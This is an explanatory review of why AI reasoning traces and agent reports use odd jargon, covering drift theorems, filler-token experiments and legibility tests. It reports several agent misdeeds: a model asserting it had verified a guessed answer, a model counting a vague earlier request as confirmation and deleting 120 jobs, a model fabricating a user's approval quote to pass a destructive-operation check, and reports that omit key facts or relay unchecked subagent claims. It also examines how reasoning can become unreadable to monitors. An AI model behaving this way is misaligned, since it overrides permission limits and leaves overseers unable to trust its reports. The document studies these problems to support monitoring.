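Deng says he now catches himself describing things as "byte-identical" or "[something]-gated", and has heard others in the technology industry use such expressions. Qué!'s *Nace el 'dialecto Claudés'* (2026) reports that programmers pick up the jargon after spending all day with Claude Code, and places the phenomenon between AI culture and parody. One programmer wrote online that "seam" had entered their company's official descriptions of roles and responsibilities. TIC's en la Web cites a Business Insider report that some technology circles treat people who need Claudish translated as outsiders.

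All of this evidence is anecdotal, and some of it is meant as a joke. People may also notice a term more after reading that Claude overuses it. Recordings of unscripted speech from before and after people began using coding agents would be better evidence than word counts from recent documents, which Claude may have written or edited.

If people are adopting the style, Claude's reports could become easier to read without any change in the model. Deng considers this practical because someone who knows the style can understand an agent's output immediately instead of repeatedly asking for an explanation. This would mainly help people who work with agents every day. TIC's en la Web contrasts the trend with efforts to make public information clearer, and objects that people are learning the machine's style when they could ask it to use theirs.

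### Approving work from the agent's own report

People who supervise coding agents often have to approve changes based on a short report. Pilot users of Mythos 5 told Anthropic that its writing was hard to follow in places and that it volunteered less explanation of ongoing work. The missing explanation may be the bigger problem, because a reader can look up an unfamiliar term but not a fact the report leaves out.

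An invented example is "Cutover gated on backfill; rollback load-bearing." A plain version might be "We can't switch to the new database until it contains the old records, and a third of them are still missing. If the switch fails, we'll depend on being able to go back, and I haven't tested that." The plain version adds facts that the short one leaves out, namely that a third of the records are missing and the fallback is untested. Deng's translator could explain the terms, but it couldn't recover those facts.

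Plain wording doesn't make a report accurate either. The training review of Opus 5 includes a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its chain of thought, the model decided that without a clearer picture, "I'll go with B". Its reply then claimed, as if it had checked, that only one option kept the diagonals consistent when folded. Both texts were in ordinary English, but only someone who could read the reasoning could tell that the claim was false. If Opus 5 had reasoned in the notation of the card puzzle, the guess would have been much harder to detect.

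A model can also stretch ordinary words. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 received a reminder that deleting data required explicit confirmation in the current turn of the conversation. It decided that the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" counted as confirmation and deleted 120 jobs. During internal use, when a check required the user's explicit approval for a destructive operation, Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation of approval that the user had never written. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

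Another risk arises when an AI agent starts subagents to do parts of a job, because its report could repeat a claim in a subagent's jargon without explaining or checking it. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the Opus 5 system card, Mythos 5 cited internal evidence that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Anthropic considered the review broadly reasonable and plans to study settings with several agents.

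For decisions with serious consequences, the reviewer needs evidence not written by the agent, such as the test system's log, the list of changed files, or the record of what the user typed. A clearly worded report makes it easier to check each claim against that evidence.

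## Why do odd words appear, and do they help the model reason?

An odd word in a reasoning trace may help the model reach its answer, or it may be a habit with no effect. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025) lists six possible reasons such words appear. It is by 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, who thinks several of the reasons may be true at once. For example, a word could start as an accident and later become useful.

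### Six explanations

The explanations imply different results if a researcher edits the odd words in a trace and has the model continue from there. 1a3orn predicts the effect of deleting the words for the first three explanations in this table. The other entries follow from the explanations.

| Explanation | After deleting the odd words | After replacing them |
|---|---|---|
| They form a more efficient language | The model does much worse | A good English translation works but takes more tokens |
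| They are accidental by-products of reward | The model does about as well, or slightly worse | Almost any replacement works |
| They are filler that breaks a rut | The model does somewhat worse | Other irrelevant text of similar length works |
| They result from undirected drift | The model loses whatever the words meant | Ordinary English works just as well |
| They result from conflicting learned tendencies | Little changes, because the conflict remains | Little changes, for the same reason |

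The sixth explanation is that the model uses odd words to hide its plans. If so, replacing those words with plain ones should make the plans easier to read without making the model worse at its task.

Under the efficient-language explanation, training rewards words that let the model think more compactly. The change might begin with a familiar word used in a slightly new sense, such as o3's "watchers", and then spread. 1a3orn expects word frequencies in such a language to follow the same curve as in human languages, where a few words are very common and most are rare. Finding that curve would be weak evidence for the explanation, because random typing can produce a similar one.

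Filler might help a stuck language model by acting as a break. The model can only keep writing, but irrelevant text would put some distance between its failed attempts and the next one. In one trace, o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then returned to the question. The repetition may have helped, or the model may have recovered in spite of it. If the explanation is right, odd words should come in large blocks, and models that can use tools should produce fewer of them, since a tool's output also interrupts a run of failed attempts.

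Odd words may appear through undirected drift, much as speech on an isolated island changes over centuries without becoming better suited to the island. If drift were the only cause, training a model to keep to human language would not hurt its performance. 1a3orn believes it does somewhat, so drift is probably not the whole explanation.

Odd words might come from conflicting tendencies. Two habits that work well separately could produce nonsense when a question triggers both, much as an absent-minded person puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. If so, odd words should appear mainly with unusual questions and should not become much more common over training. But o3's use of "watchers" and "scoreboard" grew during training, which counts against this explanation for those words.

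In any editing test, a model may do worse simply because the edited text no longer looks like something it would normally write. A fair test would also delete ordinary, unimportant words from similar places and compare the effects.

### How reward can reinforce a useless word

The by-product account depends on how crudely outcome-based reinforcement learning assigns credit. 1a3orn compares the model to an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and then always wears them. In training, it would work like this:

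1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem.
2. In one attempt it reasons well, happens to repeat a word a few times, and reaches the right answer.
3. The reward depends only on the answer, so it applies to the whole attempt.
4. Training makes everything in that attempt slightly more likely, including the repetition.
5. The next time the model reasons in a similar way, it is more likely to repeat the word. If it succeeds again, the habit grows stronger.

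A common training method compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. In simplified form, attempt i changes the model in the direction

(R<sub>i</sub> − μ) · Σ<sub>t</sub> ∇ log π(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>).

Here R<sub>i</sub> is the reward for the attempt, μ is the group's average reward, x is the prompt, and y<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t. The term with ∇ is the change that makes that token more likely after the text before it. The multiplier R<sub>i</sub> − μ is the same for every token in the attempt, whether it belongs to the crucial step or a useless repetition.

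Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25, so the multiplier is +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. If a useless word appears in one success and three failures, the effects roughly cancel, since 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0. But if it happens to appear in one success and only one failure, the net effect is +0.5.

A useless word therefore gains nothing on average, so the by-product account requires the word to appear more often in successful attempts by chance. This can happen because training uses a limited number of attempts. Once the word appears in almost every attempt, successes and failures contain it equally often, and the reward does not train the model to drop it unless it penalizes length.

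*CWM* (2025) describes Meta's Code World Model, a language model for programming. The paper reports that gibberish usually lowers reward and becomes less common early in reinforcement learning. It can become more common later, when some attempts that contain gibberish succeed and training reinforces them. Meta saw this increase especially in long software-engineering tasks.

To stop gibberish from increasing, Meta discarded any attempt that contained a token both rare in general and very improbable at that point, with a probability below about one in 950,000. The increase stopped, which supports the idea that rewarding attempts containing gibberish led the model to produce more of it. However, *CWM* gives no figures on how common the gibberish was or whether it helped. The filter would probably miss o3's "illusions" and "overshadow", which are ordinary English words.

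Those repeated words were 1a3orn's main example of a possible by-product. Later evidence makes the example less convincing, because the repetitive loops were much rarer before o3's safety training. Something in the safety training must have contributed, so reward for correct answers during capability training can't be the main cause by itself.

### Can meaningless tokens carry computation?

Even a meaningless word might help a model, because each extra token lets it do more computation before it answers. Researchers test this with filler tokens, such as dots, that carry no information about the question. In tests from 2023, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when they answered immediately.

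Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that this limit was not fundamental. They trained small models to decide whether a list of short rows of digits contained three rows that added up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because their first digits add up to 10, as do their second digits. On lists of twelve rows, models that answered immediately scored 66%, close to guessing, while models with a row of dots before the answer scored 100%.

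At each dot, a model could add one pair of items and look for a third that completed the sum. It could check all the pairs in parallel because no pair depended on another's result. Dots are less useful for a long series of steps where each step needs the previous result, and a written chain of thought has a real advantage for such problems.

The models also learned to use filler only from worked solutions that split the problem into the same independent pairs. When they were trained on solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones, they failed to learn it in eight of nine runs. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

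Newer models do benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 to solve small systems of equations without written working. Its accuracy rose from 31% to 61% when they put filler between the question and the answer. For Kimi K2, another open-weight model, accuracy rose from 18% to 36%.

They also found intermediate results in the models' internal states at the filler positions. Their method, which used another language model to pick the most likely candidates, recovered 82–94% of these values across four kinds of task. To check that DeepSeek V3 used the results, they copied the internal states at the filler from one problem into another. The first problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th among the possible outputs, though the model gave that answer only 6.4% of the time.

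This complicates the whiteboard comparison by Levy and colleagues, in which only the written words survive from one step to the next. A language model can also use the internal states it computed at earlier tokens. Those states depend on all the preceding text, so they can hold different results for different questions even when the model writes the same row of dots.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. Filler also helped with a second calculation. When told to write "N/A" whenever the product was odd, Opus 4.5 did so in 44.5% of those cases with filler and 33.5% without. Several other models also improved on the main tasks. For example, Gemini 3 Flash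 gained 10.7 percentage points on arithmetic, and DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 on multiplication. Some, such as GLM-5, did not improve significantly on either task. The gains were generally small compared with those from written reasoning.

The best filler varied between models. Lists of animals helped Alibaba's Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code, but filler made of counting numbers did not improve its multiplication. The benefit does not always come from extra work on the question, since filler still helped Qwen3-235B in one multiplication test when the researchers stopped the filler positions from reading any earlier text.

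Baherwani and colleagues then trained Qwen3-235B with reward on multiplication, after showing it examples with many kinds of filler. Within about 30 training steps, it was consistently using colours, fruits and the words of the NATO alphabet. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts was only about one percentage point higher than without filler. Because the benefit was so small, the consistent use of these words looks like an accidental by-product. It arose less directly than in the red-socks story, though, because the researchers applied the reward only to the answer tokens.

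If o3 writes "overshadow" many times in a row, the repetition could help by giving the model extra computation, even if the word means nothing. A researcher could not tell whether the meaning or the computation helped just by deleting the repeated words, because that removes both. The researcher would also need to replace them with the same number of filler tokens, and to try several kinds of filler, since a model may work well with one kind and badly with another.

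### How much of the reasoning does the visible text carry?

Readable text can also contribute less to a model's answer than it seems to. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS on multiple-choice questions. At each point in a reasoning trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in two main ways. They trained a probe, a small program, to predict it from the model's internal states, and they used another language model as a monitor to predict it from only the text so far.

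On general-knowledge questions, the probe could often identify the answer long before the monitor could. One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence from the start, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative.

The researchers compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose over the trace. On graduate-level science questions, the two rates were closer together, which suggests that the written steps were helping.

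| Model | General knowledge | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is large for R1 and smaller for GPT-OSS. On the general-knowledge questions, stopping R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Much of the text was therefore unnecessary for choosing an answer, though it might still have been useful for checking or explaining it.

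Some familiar phrases did reflect uncertainty. Backtracking, sudden realisations and second thoughts were about half as common per step in R1's answers when the probe was confident throughout. But they did not consistently come just before or just after a change in the probe's prediction.

Sullivan and Koller tested whether their own reward-trained models relied on their chains of thought by replacing each trace with one of similar length that the same model had written for another question. The probability of the original answer fell in every model, so the traces were more than interchangeable filler. But a trace about another question may mislead a model, and replacing an entire trace doesn't show how much any odd word contributes.

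In a deletion test, Baherwani and colleagues found text that earned a model reward without helping it reason. Qwen3-235B had to solve two school mathematics problems in sequence. Its reward depended on the second answer and fell as the share of its text about the second problem increased. The model learned to reduce that share by writing more about the first problem, not by using an efficient code to pack work on the second problem into that text. Deleting the text about the first problem did not make the second answer less accurate, but deleting the text about the second problem did.

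### Human shorthand in DeepSeek V3.2

In 2026, 1a3orn looked for signs of an efficient new language in DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model's sentences became more clipped as the reasoning went on. It dropped forms of "to be", left out spaces after commas, and occasionally put Chinese words into English sentences. DeepSeek had penalised long reasoning during training, so the model might seem to have invented a way to save tokens.

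The abbreviations often saved nothing:

| Full word | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

People save effort by writing "Dg" instead of "Dog" because they write one letter at a time. A language model reads and writes "Dog" as a single unit, called a token, so "Dg" is longer for the model. 1a3orn restored the full words in one abbreviated passage and reduced it from 92 tokens to 89.

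Chinese text in one trace contained another clue. The model wrote 也不知到, which makes no sense, instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters are both pronounced *dào*, so people who type Chinese by pronunciation can easily pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't use a keyboard, so it probably learned the mistake from human text.

Both findings suggest that DeepSeek V3.2 was imitating the hurried notes of people working on a problem. Reward may still have made that style more common, and dropping small words probably does save tokens. The evidence covers only one model and one kind of puzzle, and it does little to explain o3's "vantage illusions parted", which doesn't look like human notes. But it is a good reason not to assume that shorthand in a trace is efficient or the first stage of a new language.

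### Is drift the default?

The DeepSeek analysis became part of a dispute about what happens when developers reward only correct answers and do nothing to keep the reasoning readable. Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote OpenAI's study of metagaming, thinks familiar words will then take on new meanings by default. The pseudonymous writers 1a3orn and nostalgebraist think the outcome depends on a model's starting text and the details of its training, and they attribute the extreme cases to particular training histories.

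Schoen's best evidence is that o3's unusual uses of "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more frequent before any safety training. OpenAI reports that reasoning about oversight also increased in more recent training runs, but it gives word counts for only one run.

Schoen also points to other companies' models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reward but without first showing it examples of readable reasoning, and found that its output mixed languages and was hard to read. The gibberish in Meta's model is another example, from an unrelated model family. On this view, readable models are weak evidence against drift, because their developers may have trained the reasoning text to stay readable.

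The other side's best evidence is that o3's reasoning is so unusual. nostalgebraist has read reasoning from many model families, including Gemini, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, and found nothing as strange. Some of these models are more capable than o3, so strong performance evidently doesn't require such language. 1a3orn adds that GPT-5 may have learned its odd words from o3's traces. If so, the two models count as only one piece of evidence, though outsiders can't confirm how OpenAI trained GPT-5.

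An apparent case from another model family turned out to be much weaker than it looked. A researcher known as Jozdien had found highly illegible reasoning in DeepSeek-R1. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same code and 100 science questions, but with a different company running the model.

| Measure | Original company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
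| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The rate of incorrect answers fell from 78% to 48% on the questions whose original traces were least legible. The most likely explanation is that the first company had set up the model badly. Jozdien found the result convincing and accepted that the paper had not supported some of its claims. So garbled text can come from a fault in how a company runs a model, even if the model's vocabulary has not changed.

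Jozdien also pointed out that gibberish might help a model more than stopping early would, even if readable reasoning would help it more than gibberish. The correction does not affect this point. nostalgebraist doubts that the gibberish in these traces helped, but did not test this. A test would need to cut off the reasoning where it becomes illegible and ask the model for an answer.

The two sides disagree less than their exchanges suggest. Schoen doesn't claim that models invent a complete language, or that o3's repetitive loops are the default. 1a3orn would not be surprised if models used "watchers" as a name for a grader, but considers this mere jargon. It remains unclear how often meanings change without countermeasures, and by how much. Current evidence from o3 shows that such changes can happen during outcome-based training, but one well-documented case is not enough to call them the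 default.

nostalgebraist objects that Schoen's view is hard to test. An illegible model counts in its favour, while a readable one may have had undisclosed countermeasures. The same uncertainty affects the opposite view, since a readable model is evidence against default drift only if its developers left the wording alone. Disclosure of whether they did would help both sides.

A controlled experiment would help more. Researchers could train several copies of one model, rewarding only correct answers and adding no penalty for length or wording. Half the copies would start from ordinary English reasoning and half from traces that already contained odd words. At intervals, the researchers would have every copy continue the same sentences to see whether familiar words had changed meaning.

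If Schoen is right, meanings should shift in most of the copies, including those that started from ordinary English. If particular histories matter more, large shifts should occur mainly in the copies that started from odd text. To test whether the changed words help the model reason, the researchers could then delete them or replace them with plain English or filler. Repeating the experiment with models from several families would show whether the result was specific to one family.

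## Can a model trained only on right answers keep human language?

A model trained only on right answers can keep human language, but a reward for right answers does not guarantee it. The dispute over default drift is partly about what this reward allows and partly about what training with it usually does. In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller proved that the reward sets no limit on how far a model's language can drift. Two of the three small models they trained with it also became harder to read than copies trained on worked examples. Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point.

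### Measuring drift

Sullivan and Koller treat human language as a probability distribution. For a prompt x, let P(z, y | x) be the probability that a person would write the chain of thought z and then the answer y, and let π(z, y | x) be the same probability for the model. They define language drift as

LD(π) = E<sub>x</sub> [ Σ<sub>z,y</sub> P(z, y | x) · ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ].

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from human language to the model. For each reply a person might write to a prompt, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that a person writes it and the probability that the model does. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each reply by how likely a person is to write it. E<sub>x</sub> averages the result over prompts. Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do. It is measured in nats, and a drift of 1 nat means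 that a typical human reply is about 2.7 times less likely to come from the model than from a person.

Nobody can calculate P for real prompts, but the proofs require only that P exists, stays fixed, and gives every possible text a probability above zero.

The direction of the comparison matters because drift becomes large when a model stops writing what people write, while adding strange text has much less effect. If a model writes like a person in half its traces and produces gibberish in the other half, every human reply is half as likely as before, so the drift is only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

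### Reward for right answers sets no limit

A toy case shows why. Suppose a model has only two possible chains of thought, "sum" and "blip", and reaches the right answer 80% of the time after either one. People write "sum" 99% of the time. If the model writes "sum" with probability q, its expected reward is 0.8q + 0.8(1 − q), which is 0.8 for every value of q. The drift in the traces is

0.99 · ln(0.99 / q) + 0.01 · ln(0.01 / (1 − q)).

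| How often the model writes "sum" | Expected reward | Drift in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| One time in a million | 0.8 | 13.6 |
| One time in a trillion | 0.8 | 27.3 |

The drift can grow forever while the reward stays the same.

Sullivan and Koller prove this for any starting model and any task that meets their assumptions. They define a training run as any sequence of saved models in which the expected reward never falls. For each prompt, they take the chain of thought that people are least likely to write and attach the best answer to it. They then blend this reply into the starting model in increasing proportions. The reward can't fall, because the added reply always gives the best answer. Every other chain of thought becomes vanishingly rare, so the drift has no upper limit.

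*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the same gap in the reward. Infinitely many models can score perfectly, and one that always gives the same correct output scores as well as one that keeps the full variety of correct outputs. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can break the tie. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the ideal model approaches the starting model with its wrong outputs removed, so "sum" and "blip" would keep their original proportions. Dymetman argues that real models usually can't represent this ideal exactly, and that weakening the penalty then tends to push them towards a few correct outputs.

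The proof of unlimited drift uses a drifted model constructed by hand, so it does not show that ordinary training would ever produce one. Sullivan and Koller say that reward allows drift but does not cause it by itself.

### Worked examples do set a limit

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a reason to keep the wording of its examples. Suppose the examples use "sum" 90% of the time and the model starts at 99%. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

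−0.9 · ln q − 0.1 · ln(1 − q),

which starts at 0.47. Sullivan and Koller define a supervised run as one in which the loss never rises. The model's use of "sum" can then fall no lower than about 67%, where the loss is back to 0.47, and the drift stays below 0.35 nats. If the model wrote "sum" only one time in a million, the loss would be 12.4.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. If the loss never rises, the model stays within a fixed distance of the examples. The examples are a fixed distance from human language, so the model's drift from human language has a finite limit.

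However, a finite limit can be enormous. Its formula includes the probability that people write a text divided by the probability that the text appears among the examples, using whichever possible text makes this ratio largest. If people are twice as likely to write each token of some 256-token trace, that ratio is 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>77</sup>. The limit also doesn't keep language readable if the examples are strange, as they might be if they came from another model's odd reasoning. Sullivan and Koller accept that a supervised run could drift further than a reinforcement learning run on the same task, since their result compares only the maximum drift that each method allows.

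### Does limiting drift cost reward?

According to the most worrying of the three theorems, for any cap developers put on drift, some looser cap allows a model with a higher expected reward.

A model has infinite drift if it never writes something that people sometimes write. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a perfect model, which always gives the best answer, has infinite drift, and any model under a finite cap on drift must make some mistakes. Blending a little of the perfect model into the best model under the cap raises the reward. Since no model under the cap can earn more than the best one, the blend's drift must exceed the cap.

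Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers may be unable to make advanced models' reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance. The proof doesn't establish this, because a model can improve by changing only its answers. For example, if people get a kind of problem right 90% of the time, a model could write exactly the chains of thought that people write and still be right more often by changing some of the final answers.

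| How often the model answers correctly | Drift in nats |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |

The model has almost reached a perfect score for about 1 nat of drift, and its reasoning still reads exactly as before.

Sullivan and Koller concede that the theorem doesn't require any change in the chain of thought, but argue that a change in the answers alone would still be language drift. For example, people usually reason their way to a wrong answer on some very hard tasks. If a model wrote the same faulty reasoning and then gave the right answer, its words could no longer have their usual meaning.

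That description fits a model that uses the faulty text to find the answer. But the model might instead work out the answer in its internal states and ignore the text, as the filler experiments suggest some models can partly do. This would be just as bad for a monitor, but the meanings of the words wouldn't have changed.

A model could also write, in plain English, a correct argument that people seldom find. If people write that argument once in a thousand attempts and the model writes it 99.9% of the time, the drift is 6.9 nats, ten times that of the model that writes gibberish in half its traces. The measure doesn't distinguish unusual language from unusually good reasoning, so the theorem doesn't show that better reasoning has to be harder to read.

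Sullivan and Koller did not test the trade-off and leave open how much drift a useful gain in reward would require. Other experiments suggest that keeping reasoning readable can make a model perform worse. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports that as models got better at reasoning, their chains of thought shifted towards the language that dominated their original training text. Harder tasks made the shift stronger. Methods that kept the reasoning in the intended language reduced performance, and DeepSeek found the same when it rewarded R1 for consistent language.

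Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found a similar trade-off at OpenAI. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding correct answers and slightly penalizing movement away from the starting model. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways, and later became "largely unintelligible", although the answers were still right. Kirchner and colleagues then trained a model to write solutions that a smaller model could check. These stayed readable, but the model was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. They call this difference a "legibility tax".

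The legibility tax may be avoidable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a system in which one model solves the problem and another rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check. This improved legibility without reducing accuracy. The result is compatible with the theorem because the solver's language remains unrestricted. The rewritten solution is useful for checking answers, but it gives a monitor a translation instead of the reasoning that produced the answer.

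### Thirty small training runs

To see whether drift happens in practice, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Base models have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The training used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. Sullivan and Koller trained each model five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised fine-tuning, using a different random seed each time, for a total of 30 runs. The problems are easy for current frontier models but were hard for these, so they could stand in for a new and difficult task.

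Before training, the models tended to answer a question, then invent another and answer that too. The grader counted only the last answer, so a model could raise its score a lot just by learning to stop after the first answer.

| Model | Untrained, first of several answers correct | Untrained, last answer correct | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
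| Llama | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% |

Sullivan and Koller add the two untrained scores to estimate what each model could already do. For Qwen the total is 61%, so about two-thirds of its improvement under reinforcement learning came from learning to stop. Llama rose from a total of 8% to 23%, and Gemma from 3% to 12%, so both must have learned something new. The researchers hypothesise that odd language is a side effect of a model having to discover new behaviour. If so, the language of Llama and Gemma should drift, but Qwen's should not.

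The researchers could not measure drift directly, so they tested how easily other models could follow the reasoning. They cut each trace off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and gave the truncated traces to three small instruction-following models. Without seeing the question, these models had to guess the original model's final answer. For example, if a trace has already worked out that Sarah spent $12 on notebooks and $4 on pens, a reader can guess that the answer will be $16. A guess counted as correct if it matched the original model's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

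The next table shows the difference between the two training methods, summed over all cut points. A negative number means traces were harder to follow after reinforcement learning. The figures are areas between curves, not percentages, so they show direction and relative size.

| Who guessed | Versions compared | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside models | Best from each run | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
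| Outside models | Similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Other runs of the same model and method | Best from each run | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Other runs of the same model and method | Similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

Outside models found the Llama and Gemma traces harder to follow after reinforcement learning, and Qwen showed almost no difference, as predicted. The difference for Llama and Gemma remained in the comparison at similar accuracy. That comparison is important because a weaker model makes more arithmetic mistakes, and a reader who does the sums correctly will then guess a different answer from the model's.

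The sample traces are clumsy but not garbled. After reinforcement learning, a Llama model wrote that Siobhan has two fewer jewels than Aaron, "which is 2 - 25 = 23". In a problem where Lily made 50 friends and Amy made 20 more, a Gemma model reached the correct total of 120 by adding 20 to 100, which it wrongly labeled "Lily's total friends". Supervised fine-tuning also produced nonsense, including "15 - 15 = 5 cars". None of this resembles o3's "vantage illusions parted", and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their models is much milder than in some frontier traces.

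The evidence that novelty causes drift is also thin. Qwen is the only model that mostly used abilities it already had, but it is also the largest of the three and by far the most accurate. Training one model on both a familiar and an unfamiliar task would be a better test. The main comparison is also between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, not between a model before and after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to write like the worked solutions, which may have made their traces unusually easy to follow. The gap could therefore exist even if reinforcement learning changed the models' original language very little.

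### Do separate runs develop different language?

The last two rows of the table come from a test of whether runs drift in the same direction. Sullivan and Koller replaced the outside readers with the other four runs of the same model and training method. For both Llama and Gemma, runs of the same model were worse at following one another after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that each reinforcement learning run developed its own linguistic behaviour. If they are right, a model may be a poor monitor of another model's reasoning even when both were trained on the same problems.

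This would fit Lewis's signalling game, in which identical learners can settle on different codes. But the result has other explanations. The supervised runs all copied the same solutions, so they already shared a style. Reinforcement learning may also have made the models worse at guessing from any traces.

Sibling runs may share some habits. In the table, for both Llama and Gemma, the disadvantage of reinforcement learning was smaller when sibling runs did the guessing than when outside models did, in all four comparisons. This is only weak evidence, because the readers differ in ability. Testing whether each run can follow its own traces better than its siblings' traces would be more informative.

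### Is guessing the answer a good test of legibility?

A reader may fail to guess the answer from a trace for reasons other than odd language. The trace might leave the decisive calculation until the end or skip steps that the reader can't fill in.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, ran a similar test on about 84,000 traces from 12 larger models. They gave weaker models parts of each trace and measured how often the weaker models reached the correct answer. GPT-OSS-120B solved the problems most accurately of the 12, but its traces ranked second to last on this test. Its traces were fairly short and had the least repetition, so the low score may reflect missing steps more than strange words.

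Roytburg and colleagues also checked whether the partial-trace test predicts how well a weak monitor can spot wrong reasoning. They planted errors in the traces and found that, in mathematics, the monitor tended to raise fewer false alarms on traces from models with higher test scores (a rank correlation of 0.90). The result held partly for logic puzzles. It disappeared for graduate-level science questions once they took trace length into account, probably because the monitor lacked the necessary knowledge. They did not test human readers.

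Some evidence suggests that people and small models have similar difficulties. Kirchner and colleagues gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. As the model trained only for correctness drifted, the contractors became slower and less accurate. They did better with solutions from the model that had learned to write for a small checker. Partial-trace guessing is therefore a reasonable proxy for whether a reader can follow a mathematical argument, but a much weaker one for whether a monitor would recognise a plan to cheat.

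### Reinforcement learning often stays close to the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found a tendency in reinforcement learning that works against drift. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, rewarding success without penalizing movement away from the starting model. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the model's older skills much better than supervised fine-tuning did. It also moved the model less, as measured by the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, which is the drift formula with the starting model in place of human language.

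The toy case shows why this might happen. A model that writes "sum" 99% of the time will also write it in about 99% of its practice attempts. The "sum" and "blip" chains of thought earn the same reward, so on average training doesn't push the balance either way. The balance can still shift by chance, and the reward won't then restore it. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, this kind of training leads to the perfect-scoring model closest to the starting one. This is consistent with the proof of unlimited drift, which covers every path that reward allows, including very unlikely ones.

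To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions. The two that used the model's own current attempts kept it close to the starting model, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers, while the two that used fixed outside text moved it further. In a small image-recognition experiment, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the starting model's outputs preserved old skills better than reinforcement learning did. How far supervised fine-tuning moves a model therefore depends on the examples.

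Two other groups found similar patterns. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Again, reinforcement learning damaged old skills less, and removing the penalty for moving away from the original model usually made little difference. The tests included instruction-trained versions of the same Llama and Qwen models that Sullivan and Koller used, so small size alone can't explain the conflicting results.

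*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a model's next-token probabilities before and after training. More than 83% of token positions barely changed with DAPO, the method Sullivan and Koller also used, and more than 98% barely changed with a more restrictive method. Where the probabilities did change, training mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already plausible. This makes it less likely that a model will suddenly produce many invented strings. It is weaker evidence against familiar words taking on new meanings, because a trace of 1,000 tokens could still contain up to 170 positions where the probabilities had changed noticeably.

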